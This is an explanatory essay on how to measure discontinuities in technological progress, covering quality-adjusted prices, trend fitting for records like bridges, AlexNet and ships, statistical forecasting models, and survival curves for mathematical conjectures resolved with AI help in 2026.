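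Our World in Data's *Light at Night* explains that the price of light depends on the prices of fuel and equipment as well as on efficiency. The 1883 bulb gave ten times as much light per watt as the early gas lamp, but its light was not necessarily ten times cheaper, because electricity and gas had different prices. In a United Kingdom series that includes all three factors, a million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in year-2000 pounds.

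According to *The Price of Nails since 1700*, Nordhaus estimated that the real price of light fell about 3,400-fold between 1800 and 1992. He found that traditional price indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 over roughly the same period. These indexes track the prices of candles, lamps and fuel, so they miss most of the gain when people switch from one to another.

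A conventional price index can even record an improvement as a price rise. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of passengers switching from ships to aeroplanes. If a flight costs twice as much as a voyage and the index replaces one fare with the other, the journey seems to double in price, although the passengers chose to pay more for a faster trip.

Pricing a service works best when one number describes it well. Lumen-hours don't measure how cleanly a lamp burns, so a price series based on them somewhat understates the value of kerosene lamps, which burned more cleanly than earlier light sources. Medical treatment is harder to price because the service is better health, and the analyst has to decide what that is worth.

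### Heart attacks: dearer treatment, cheaper survival

Cutler and colleagues did this for heart attacks in a 1998 journal article. They had detailed bills from one large teaching hospital from 1983 to 1994, and records of roughly 230,000 elderly patients a year from 1984 to 1991 from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. In those years, the share of elderly patients who received an intensive procedure, such as bypass surgery, rose from about 10% to 40%.

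They calculated several price indexes, all relative to general inflation:

| What the index follows | Change per year |
|---|---|
| List prices of a fixed set of hospital services, as in the official index | +3.3% |
| Services that a typical patient received, updated every year | +0.7% |
| Whole treatments, such as a bypass operation | +0.4 to +0.6% |
| Cost of living, counting the value of longer survival | −1.1% (range 0.0 to −3.1%) |

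The last index takes three steps. The first values the rise in life expectancy after a heart attack, which was eight months, from 5 years 2 months to 5 years 10 months. At $25,000 per year of life, after subtracting the ordinary costs of living, this is worth about $14,600 in present value. The second step subtracts the $3,600 increase in spending on each patient, which leaves a net gain of about $11,000. The third divides that gain by $110,000, roughly what it cost to support a patient for the rest of their life. The range in the table comes from valuing a year of life at $10,000 or $50,000.

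Some of the eight months may have come from less smoking, better diets or treatments for other diseases. To allow for this, Cutler and colleagues subtracted the changes among elderly people in general, whose life expectancy rose by four months. This halved the net gain to about $5,000, so their best guess was a fall of between 0.5 and 1% a year. A later paper, *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 1999), put the fall at 1 to 2% a year.

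These rates look small mainly because of the third step. Medicare's spending per heart attack grew about 4% a year and rose by $3,600 over seven years, which implies that it started at roughly $11,000. A gain of $11,000 is about 10% of the cost of supporting the patient, but nearly 100% of the original cost of treatment. An analyst who divided by the cost of treatment would conclude that the treatment's quality-adjusted price had fallen almost to zero in seven years.

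### The later re-examination

Dauda, Dunn and Hall (2020), in *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?*, do divide by the cost of treatment. Their formula is:

price index = (new spending − value of the health gained) ÷ old spending

They applied it to Medicare patients with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia between 2001 and 2014. Without adjustment for quality, the cost of treatment rose about 1% a year faster than general inflation. With a year of life valued at $50,000, the adjusted price fell by 3.1% a year, and at $100,000 it fell by 7.4%. Over the 13 years, the adjusted price fell by about a third at the lower value and almost two thirds at the higher one.

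They also examined over 7,000 studies that compared a new treatment with the existing one. On conservative assumptions, the new treatments reduced the quality-adjusted price by 20% or more on average. Researchers may be more likely to study treatments that look worthwhile, in which case this average overstates the typical fall.

In the published version, Dunn, Hall and Dauda (2022) used more than 8,000 such studies and allowed for how quickly each treatment spread. Official statistics show medical prices rising 0.53% a year faster than general inflation from 2000 to 2017. Adjusted for quality, they fell 1.33% a year, or about 20% over the period. Slow uptake smooths this index, as it does death rates, and most care in any year is not new. An analyst looking for a jump should therefore examine a single disease or treatment.

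### How the value of life changes the jump

Suppose a new treatment costs $15,000 instead of $10,000, and patients live three months longer. A conventional index shows a 50% price rise if it compares the two bills, or no change if the agency links the new treatment in. The quality-adjusted result depends on the value of a year of life. Suppose also that the quality-adjusted price had been falling by 2% a year, and the last record was a year old.

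| Value of a year of life | Change in quality-adjusted price | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25% rise | None |
| $20,000 | No change | None |
| $30,000 | 25% fall | 13 |
| $40,000 | 50% fall | 33 |
| $50,000 | 75% fall | 68 |
| $60,000 | 100% fall | Infinite |

The same clinical results can therefore count as no discontinuity, a substantial one, or an infinite one. (In practice, the earlier rate would also change with the value of life, which could make the differences smaller or larger.) At $60,000 the extra health is worth as much as the whole new bill, so the index reaches zero. The analyst should then report the net gain per patient in dollars instead of percentage changes, and compare it with the gains from earlier treatments.

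Some researchers avoid choosing a value for extra life by dividing spending by the years of life gained. If the old treatment gave patients one extra year and the new one adds three months to that, the price per year rises from $10,000 to $12,000, so the new treatment looks worse. Dauda and colleagues object that this values the additional three months at the average price of the earlier months, although people would usually pay much more for the additional ones.

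### Choices to state with the result

A jump in cost depends on four further choices, and the analyst should report how much the answer changes under reasonable alternatives.

- Whose costs count. An insured patient may pay almost nothing for a very expensive drug. Cutler and colleagues count the full cost, because people eventually pay it through lower wages, higher prices or taxes. The analyst should also use the prices that buyers really paid. In California between 1983 and 1988, list prices overstated the rise in hospital prices by 40%.
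- Which harms count. Arsenic treatment for syphilis cost patients a year of injections and sometimes their lives, so a comparison of drug prices alone would understate penicillin's advantage. Harms can also increase with a new treatment. Among the Medicare heart attack patients, the share who went back to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points. In the worst case, that would offset about a quarter of the fall in deaths.
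- What a year of life is worth. A single figure is not enough, since reasonable values differ several-fold. It is more useful to give the value at which the verdict changes. In the invented example, the jump reaches ten years at about $28,000.
- Whether to use the launch price or a later one. Early prices can include development costs or a premium for speed, as they did with nuclear weapons. Later prices include the benefit of better production. Suppose the drug with demand of 100 − 2P had gone on sale at $30 and fallen to $10 five years later. The surplus would have been $400 a year at launch and $1,600 after the price cut, so the discovery would account for a quarter of the eventual gain, and cheaper manufacturing for the rest.

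## Fit the earlier trend and compute the jump

Once the analyst has chosen a metric and collected its earlier values, computing the jump is easy arithmetic. But the analyst's choices about the earlier trend can change the answer several-fold.

The George Washington Bridge is a convenient example, using figures from Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*:

1. Choose where the trend starts. Korzekwa starts in 1826, when the longest suspension span was 176 metres.
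2. Choose its form. He treats the growth as linear, meaning about the same number of metres each year.
3. Compute the earlier rate. The record stood at 564 metres in 1929, so it had grown by 388 metres in 103 years, or about 3.8 metres a year.
4. Convert the new value to years. In 1931 the bridge added more than 500 metres, which is over 130 years of progress at that rate.
5. Subtract the years elapsed. Only two years had passed since 1929, so the jump is still about 130 years.
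6. Judge whether the jump is robust, by looking at how closely the earlier records follow the trend.

For an exponential trend, the analyst uses logarithms in steps 3 and 4. A curve through the same two records grows by about 1.1% a year, and at that rate the extra 500 metres would have taken about 56 years. The jump is then 54 years, which is substantial but not large.

### Rules for choosing the trend

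AI Impacts limits this freedom with a few rules of thumb. It expects a trend to be linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and it doesn't generally search for curves that fit better. If a record does not curve upwards, AI Impacts tends to treat it as linear. In ambiguous cases it leans towards exponential. This is usually the cautious choice for a rising metric, because an exponential curve predicts more progress, which makes the jump smaller.

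The trend doesn't have to start with the first record. If a metric was almost flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, AI Impacts might compare a 1992 record only with progress since 1967. It keeps the old trend after a single discontinuity, but after two in a row it expects the faster progress to continue, so it uses the new trend from the third point.

Land speed records show how much the size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. No record was more than ten years ahead of a single linear trend through all the records. When AI Impacts split the same records into several linear trends, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

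AI Impacts calculates the rate as the average progress between the first and last points of the chosen period, instead of fitting a line through all the points. The points in between affect only the researcher's choice of period and form. This method is simple, but an error in either endpoint directly affects the rate.

When a source gives a range of values, AI Impacts enters the highest value it is confident of. For a 1909 record reported as 10 to 12, it enters 10. If it knows only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it enters 2015. Underestimating a record makes the next jump look bigger, so AI Impacts may also note the higher figure where it would make a difference.

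Columbus's second voyage is a good reason not to skip the final step. It was much faster than his first, and AI Impacts calculates a 1,465-year discontinuity in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. But the second crew had experience and were heading for a place they knew existed. Crossing times also vary, and with a longer history of crossings the first voyage would probably not have been a record.

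Missing records can also distort the result, though an analyst can sometimes limit the error. AI Impacts found no transatlantic speed records for the fifteen years before Concorde's in 1973, but it found a slower flight from 1979 by an aircraft built in 1965. Even if someone had matched that slower flight's speed in 1965, Concorde would still have been around twenty years ahead of the earlier trend.

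### AlexNet on three scales

AlexNet was a neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give 25.8% for 2011. That is enough to calculate the jump on three scales:

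raw error: (25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

logarithm of error: ln(25.8 ÷ 16.4) ÷ ln(28.2 ÷ 25.8) − 1 ≈ 4.1 years

inverse of error: (1/16.4 − 1/25.8) ÷ (1/25.8 − 1/28.2) − 1 ≈ 5.7 years

These figures agree with the rounded 3, 4 and 6 years in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. AlexNet's makers also entered a version trained on extra data, which had an error rate of 15.3% and would be 3.4, 4.9 or 7.1 years ahead.

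The answers differ because each calculation assumes a different trend. A straight line on the logarithmic scale means that the error falls by about 8.5% a year. At that rate, it would take 5.1 years to fall from 25.8% to 16.4%, even if the analyst redraws the same curve on a graph of raw error. Changing the scale changes the jump only if the analyst also fits a new straight line, which assumes a different trend.

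AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate more plausible than the raw error rate. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so the raw rate is unlikely to fall by the same amount every year.

Another problem with raw error is that no entry could have produced a substantial discontinuity on this trend. A straight line falling 2.4 percentage points a year from 25.8% reaches zero in less than 11 years, so even a perfect program in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead.

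All three calculations also depend on a single earlier interval. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous", because a line, an exponential and a hyperbola can all pass through any two suitable points. The rate is almost as uncertain, so the table gives the jump in years if the 2011 error had been one percentage point lower or higher.

| Winning error in 2011 | Raw error | Logarithm | Inverse |
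|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

A difference of one point is quite possible because the test changed. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, removing some, such as "New Zealand beach", that were hard to locate within a picture. They changed another 90 in 2012. The improvement measured between 2010 and 2011 may be too large if the new categories were easier, or too small if they were harder.

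The available data do not support a claim that AlexNet was a substantial discontinuity, but they can't rule one out with much confidence either.

### The largest ship

Ships have many more earlier records, but the size of the jump still depends on the form of the trend. AI Impacts puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of a ship's capacity, and 407 years ahead of one in weight. On a hyperbolic trend, it is only 11 or 13 years ahead.

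A hyperbola of this kind gets steeper until it reaches infinity at a particular date. AI Impacts found that 1 ÷ tonnage³ for the Royal Navy's record ships fell in a roughly straight line that would reach zero, meaning infinite tonnage, in about 1869. On this trend, a ship of any size should appear by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years early, however large it was.

The *Great Eastern* thus has about the largest jump possible on the hyperbolic trend. So does HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled warship of 1860. It is 77 years ahead of the exponential trend but only nine years ahead of the hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity about nine years after 1860.

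The hyperbola fits the navy's earlier records well, although AI Impacts doesn't know why ship sizes should have followed one. But it predicts arbitrarily large ships in 1869, which nobody built, so it is a poor guide to what shipbuilders were about to achieve. An analyst who uses a curve that limits the size of the jump should report the largest jump it allows, because otherwise 11 years looks modest.

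Even with an exponential trend, the size of the jump depends on the starting point. The navy's record was 1,883 tons in 1701, 2,530 tons in 1804 and 3,759 tons in 1852, while the *Great Eastern*'s figure is 22,990 tons. Growth from 1701 to 1852 averaged about 0.46% a year, which puts the *Great Eastern* about 390 years ahead. Starting in 1804 gives growth of 0.82% a year and a jump of about 210 years. Both jumps are large, so the choice of starting point affects the conclusion much less than switching to a hyperbola does.

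### The more surprising superconductor

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* covers the highest value of this limit for any known material. Physicists measure it in kelvins (K), which are the size of Celsius degrees but are counted from absolute zero.

In 1986, researchers found a ceramic, LaBaCuO4, that superconducts at up to 35 K. Few people had expected this from a ceramic, and the accepted theory apparently ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but it was only 26 years ahead of the earlier trend, because 35 K was not very far above the existing record.

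The next year, a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, raised the record to 93 K. The record had risen from about 4 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, an average of 0.41 K a year. At that rate, the 58 K increase would have taken 141 years. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives a jump of 140 years.

The second material was less surprising in itself, since physicists already knew that this family of ceramics was worth searching. Someone studying how discoveries overturn theories should focus on 1986, although the metric jumped most in 1987.

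A third ceramic reached 105 K later in 1987. At the old rate of 0.41 K a year, the extra 12 K would equal 29 years of progress, but AI Impacts gives a jump of only 10 years. One large jump can make the next look much smaller if it is included in the earlier trend. Including the 93 K record raises the average since 1911 to about 1.2 K a year, which reproduces the 10-year figure.

A record can also be impressive without being ahead of the trend. Researchers at the University of Houston raised the superconducting temperature record at ordinary pressure from 133 K to 151 K, according to The Daily Perspective's *Houston researchers break 30-year superconductivity record, but the finish line remains distant* (2026). The old record had stood for more than 30 years (Argonne National Laboratory, *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*). Between 1911 and 1993 the record rose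 by about 1.6 K a year, so the new gain equals about 11 years of progress. It took 33 years, which puts the new record about 22 years behind that trend. If we use the slow rate from before 1986, the new record is about 11 years ahead.

### When another limit holds a technology back

Some jumps occur when a technology that has been improving for years first becomes able to compete for the record. Aeroplanes could not compete for the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic averaged 106 knots.

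The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace points out that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners' trend instead of 351. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

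Aeroplane speeds themselves had no comparable jump. AI Impacts' record of airspeeds from 1903 to 1976 has only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956.

Intercontinental missiles are a stricter case, because their range depends on their speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels much like a thrown ball. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its greatest range is:

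range = speed² ÷ acceleration due to gravity

A missile that is too slow will fall into the sea before it crosses the Atlantic. Grace estimates that even the shortest crossing requires a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft to cross before the first missile did had averaged a few hundred. The first missile to cross therefore had to beat the speed record by a wide margin, unless something else had become nearly as fast beforehand.

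The speed of the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, is uncertain, but the conclusion that the jump exceeded 100 years is secure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the speed at 5,000 knots or more, and probably nearer 10,000, which gives a jump of about 500 years. The jump would be under 100 years only if the missile had averaged less than 2,314 knots horizontally, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres.

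An observer could have predicted this jump from the speed and range of rockets, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic. An analyst should therefore look for technologies that are improving quickly but don't yet qualify for the metric, and plot them alongside the official record.

### Describing the past or simulating a forecast

Korzekwa distinguishes the question of how progress actually happened from the question of how wrong a forecaster would have been at the time. An analyst can usually answer both with the same calculation, but Korzekwa gives three kinds of case in which that doesn't work.

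- Later data may clarify the trend. Just before the first transatlantic flight, it wasn't clear whether steamships were improving linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed 500 years to match the aeroplane. A forecaster in 1919 might reasonably have assumed exponential progress and been wrong by much less.
- We may know things that nobody knew then. Records of bridges and buildings come from all over the world, and probably no one person had all of them. Secrecy makes this worse. In 1945, perhaps nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes.
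- People at the time may have had better evidence than the trend. The second transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance on the first, but the first had worked extremely badly, and the second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. A sensible forecaster would have asked when somebody would pay for another attempt, and how long it would take to get an ordinary cable working.

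AI Impacts mostly chose description. Korzekwa explains that other projects can reuse the results, that they are easier to compare across technologies, and that nobody has to guess what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. He also thinks a description is a good starting point for testing forecasting methods. He accepts that simulated forecasts may be more valuable to people who want to predict the future, and that description can mislead in cases like the second cable.

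AI Impacts generally compares each record with its best guess of the trend up to that date, as a forecaster at the time would, but it estimates that trend from whatever historical data are available today.

The two approaches also give different results for AlexNet. A forecaster in 2011 had one year of progress to extrapolate from, in which the winning error fell by 8.5%. In AlexNet's year it fell by 36%, and over the next five years it fell by an average of 33% a year, to 2.25% in 2017. With hindsight, AlexNet looks like the beginning of a faster trend.

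Hindsight also allows a different measure of how early something was. *Discontinuous Progress*, by Nuño Sempere, puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead in length, close to the 41 years it took for another ship to exceed it. The 416-year figure is an estimate of how long the old rate of progress would have taken, and both figures can be correct because shipbuilding sped up.

### How improbable was the jump?

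The size of a jump in years does not measure how surprising it was. Ten years of progress in one year may be almost impossible for a technology that improves steadily, but fairly ordinary for one whose costs go up and down. AI Impacts accounts for this when it judges robustness. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) offers a statistical alternative.

Their model is a *random walk with drift*. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks persist, so one that lowers the cost this year also lowers the expected cost in every later year.

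Suppose the analyst has *m* past yearly changes, and K is their standard deviation. For a forecast τ years ahead:

standard error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from uncertainty about the drift, which shrinks as the analyst gets more data. The estimated drift is the total change divided by *m*, so it depends only on the first and last points, just like AI Impacts' rate.

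The analyst divides the gap between the actual and forecast values by the standard error. Because K is also an estimate, the result follows a Student's t distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a normal one but gives extreme values more probability when data are scarce.

If a jump comes one year after the last record, the calculation simplifies to:

number of standard errors = (jump in years × drift) ÷ (K × √(1 + 1/m))

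Farmer and Lafond's estimates for three technologies show the difference this makes. Drift here is the average yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost.

| Technology | Drift | K | Standard errors in a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | about 21 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

Under the model, a ten-year jump for aluminium has about a 1% chance of happening in any one year, and roughly a 30% chance of happening at some point in 39 years. For transistors, a ten-year jump would be practically impossible. A smaller jump can also be very surprising. If the price of solar panels halved in a year, it would be only six years ahead of trend, but under the model the chance of a fall that large is well below 1 in 1,000.

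The formula also shows that a short record can establish little. For a new value to be among the most extreme 5%, it must differ from the forecast by about 2 times K if there are 40 earlier changes, 3 times K if there are five, and almost 16 times K if there are two. AlexNet had only one earlier change, so the analyst can't measure a spread or calculate K.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts as if from various dates in the past. Each forecast used six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was around twice as large. This seems to be because good years tend to follow good years. Once they allowed for that pattern, the model fit the data. The correction makes little difference one year ahead, but without it an analyst will exaggerate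 how improbable a jump is when the last record is several years old.

The method has other limits. Farmer and Lafond tested it only on costs, and they left out 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement. They assumed that good years follow good years to the same degree in every technology, because most of their series were too short to estimate this for each technology. They found little evidence that extreme shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies, but a sample of chemicals, electronics and household goods is weak evidence about something like nuclear weapons. If the model gives an observed event a probability of one in a trillion, the model probably doesn't apply.

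The trend can be extrapolated over total production instead of time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived a similar formula for costs that fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. For most of their 51 products, this gives much the same forecasts as a trend over time, because total production usually grows exponentially. The forecasts can differ if production suddenly surges, as it did with penicillin during the Second World War. A fall in cost may then be far ahead of the trend over time but no larger than expected from the extra production.

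Records fit the random walk less well than costs do, because a record stays the same until somebody beats it, while a cost can rise or fall every year. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product listings to study how the leading specifications of electronic components improved. They counted an advance as substantial if it improved the leading level by more than about 26%. Across 29 capabilities, 78% of episodes of substantial advance lasted only one observed year. In three-year periods that began with such an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total improvement, measured in logarithms.

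For records like these, an analyst who assumes steady progress with normally distributed shocks may mistake an ordinary step for an extraordinary one. Comparing the size of the new step with earlier steps is a useful check. If the record has often stood still for a decade and then risen by 50%, another rise of that size is not very surprising, even if it equals many years of average progress.

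## Use waiting times when a discovery happens only once

The methods described so far need a quantity that can rise or fall by degrees. Proving a famous conjecture (a mathematical statement that people suspect is true but nobody has proved) is a single yes-or-no event, with no earlier record to extrapolate. The analyst can still ask how long such discoveries usually take, and whether more of them arrived in a given year than the usual waiting times predict.

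### Hazard rates and survival curves

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event which has not yet happened will happen. A *survival curve* gives the share of problems that are still open a given number of years after somebody posed them. If the hazard rate never changes, the two are linked by a simple formula:

share still open after t years = e^(−hazard × t)

hazard = ln 2 ÷ half-life

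The half-life is the time it takes for half of the problems to be settled.

Real data have a complication, which is that many conjectures are still open, so nobody knows their waiting times. Leaving them out would make conjectures look easier than they are. The Kaplan–Meier method uses them for as long as they have been open, and then removes them from the count. Here is an invented example with five conjectures:

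| Years after posing | What happens | Number in the count just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Somebody solves A | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 30 | B has reached its present age, still open, and leaves the count | 4 | 80% |
| 50 | Somebody solves C | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 80 | D has reached its present age, still open, and leaves the count | 2 | 53% |
| 100 | Somebody solves E | 1 | 0% |

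The estimated share first drops below half at 100 years. Looking only at the three solved conjectures would have given a median of 50 years.

### How long famous conjectures last

AI Impacts applied this method to real mathematical conjectures. In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and in 2020 they updated any whose status had changed. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, and rounds the half-life to "about 100 years".

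A half-life of 100 years means a hazard of 0.69% a year. A hundred open conjectures should therefore yield about 0.7 resolutions a year, or one every 17 months on average. With the fitted half-life of 117 years, the hazard is 0.59% a year and the average wait is about 20 months.

An exponential curve also implies that age makes no difference, so a conjecture that has been open for 150 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week.

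The sample's main weakness is that it contains only conjectures people remember. If people forget old conjectures that nobody solved, the true half-life is longer than 100 years. If conjectures become notable because they resist proof, those in the sample are unusually hard, and the half-life for ordinary conjectures is shorter. Bergal lists both possibilities and adds that very recently solved conjectures are probably easier to remember. The far end of the curve is based on few conjectures. Its last point, at 750 years, is zero, and AI Impacts left it out of the fit because the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

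### Four conjectures in 2026

AI settled, or helped to settle, several very well-known conjectures in 2026.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. According to OpenAI (2026), the model found a family of much better arrangements.

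In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he found with Claude Fable, an AI model from Anthropic. The conjecture, stated by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, held that any polynomial map passing a certain test can be reversed by another polynomial map. Alpöge's map passes the test but sends three different points to the same point, so it cannot be reversed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample by computer and extended it to every higher dimension. The counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case.

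In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Finally, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had worked on with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

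The last two columns give the chance that a conjecture would stay open for at least as long as each of these did.

| Conjecture | Year proposed | Age in 2026 | Half-life of 100 years | Half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | 80 | 57% | 62% |
| Jacobian | 1939 | 87 | 55% | 60% |
| Unique Games | 2002 | 24 | 85% | 87% |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 | 31% | 37% |

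None of these ages is surprising. Even the Riemann hypothesis had almost a one in three chance of lasting as long as it did. The starting dates are debatable, but that hardly affects this conclusion. For example, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* mentions an 1884 proposal by Ludwig Kraus, and dating the Jacobian conjecture from then lowers its chance of lasting until 2026 from 55% to 37%.

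It is surprising that all four conjectures were resolved within about six months, but how surprising depends on how many conjectures of this standing were open. At the old rate, the chance of four or more resolutions in a year is about 0.6% if 100 were open and about 16% if 300 were. With 1,000 open, the old rate would give an average of seven a year, so four would be below average. These figures also assume that conjectures are resolved independently. Human mathematicians sometimes settle several problems with one new technique, so clusters should be somewhat more common than the calculation suggests.

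An analyst can't settle the question with four conjectures chosen because they were resolved in 2026. The analyst needs a list of problems written before anyone knew which ones would be resolved.

### Lists from before 2026

The best-known list of this kind is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. At an annual hazard of 0.69%, about 1.1 of the seven should have been solved by the end of 2025. One had been, so the old curve's prediction was close.

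Then two of the remaining six problems were resolved in 2026. OpenAI's model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that this was only the second Millennium problem anyone had solved. The Riemann hypothesis was the third. At the old rate, we would expect 0.04 resolutions a year from six problems, and the chance of two or more in a given year would be about 1 in 1,400. The chance of at least one such year since 2000 would be about 2%. The institute chose very hard problems, so their true hazard was probably lower than average, which makes the result even more surprising.

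The Jacobian conjecture was also on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems for the new century, according to a report quoted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*. The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes are on Smale's list too, which makes three from that list in one year. At the old rate, we would expect at most 0.12. The two lists overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

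Both lists are short. OpenAI's October release allows a larger comparison, because *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, and 63% of those were full solutions. The results included proofs for 90 of a "top 500" list of open problems ranked by AI systems.

| List | Resolutions expected per year at 0.69% | Resolutions in the release | Years of progress at the old rate |
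|---|---|---|---|
| "Top 500" problems | 3.5 | 90 | 26 |
| All problems the model attempted | 28 | about 234 | 8 |

After subtracting a year for the time that passed, the first row is a substantial discontinuity of about 25 years, and the second is less than ten years. Neither figure is reliable, because a hazard estimated from conjectures on Wikipedia may not apply to 4,000 mostly obscure problems, some of which few people had tried to solve. Also, a ranking is a fair test only if it was made before the results were known.

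AI Impacts' list would be a better choice. An analyst could check which conjectures left open in its 2020 update were still open at the start of 2026, then count how many of those were solved that year. The hazard and the test would then be based on the same kind of problem. For later years, Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project, which appears in Lean's history, is a promising source. It states open conjectures in Lean, so their exact wording is fixed before anyone solves them.

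The analyst also has to decide in advance what counts as one resolution. Another 27% of OpenAI's 372 results solved only special cases. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, on the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), but the two proofs count as one resolution.

### A jump or the end of a trend?

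AI had been getting better at mathematics before 2026. In mid-2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students (Roytburg, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, 2026). By then researchers had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 research problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, said an expert might have obtained any one of these results after a few months of work (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

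The next step was unsolved research problems. Erdős left hundreds of these, of very uneven importance. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that George Tsoukalas and colleagues built an agent that solved nine of them and checked its work in Lean. There was no clear progression from minor problems to famous ones. The summary of their paper is dated 21 May, one day after OpenAI announced its result on the famous unit distance problem, and OpenAI's model had also been working through a collection of Erdős problems when it solved that one.

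In August came OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), followed by Navier–Stokes in September and the 372 results in October. Whether this looks like a jump depends on what the analyst counts:

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research problems on which AI made progress | 23 small improvements | 9 Erdős problems in May, 10 results in August, 372 in October | A steep rise from earlier values |
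| Famous problems that AI settled or helped to settle | None | At least six between May and November | A step from zero |
| Famous problems that AI settled without human help | None | Unit distance in May, others later | A smaller step from zero, without the Riemann hypothesis |

The first count looks most like a trend, but it mixes small improvements with full proofs. The second has no earlier rate of progress, so the analyst should broaden it to famous problems settled by anyone, which the survival curve measures. That metric does seem to have jumped.

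The third count is the hardest to make. OpenAI describes the unit distance result as the first time AI solved a prominent open problem autonomously. Alpöge, however, guided the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). Nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much help the model had with most of the October results, because the company published its prompts for only ten.

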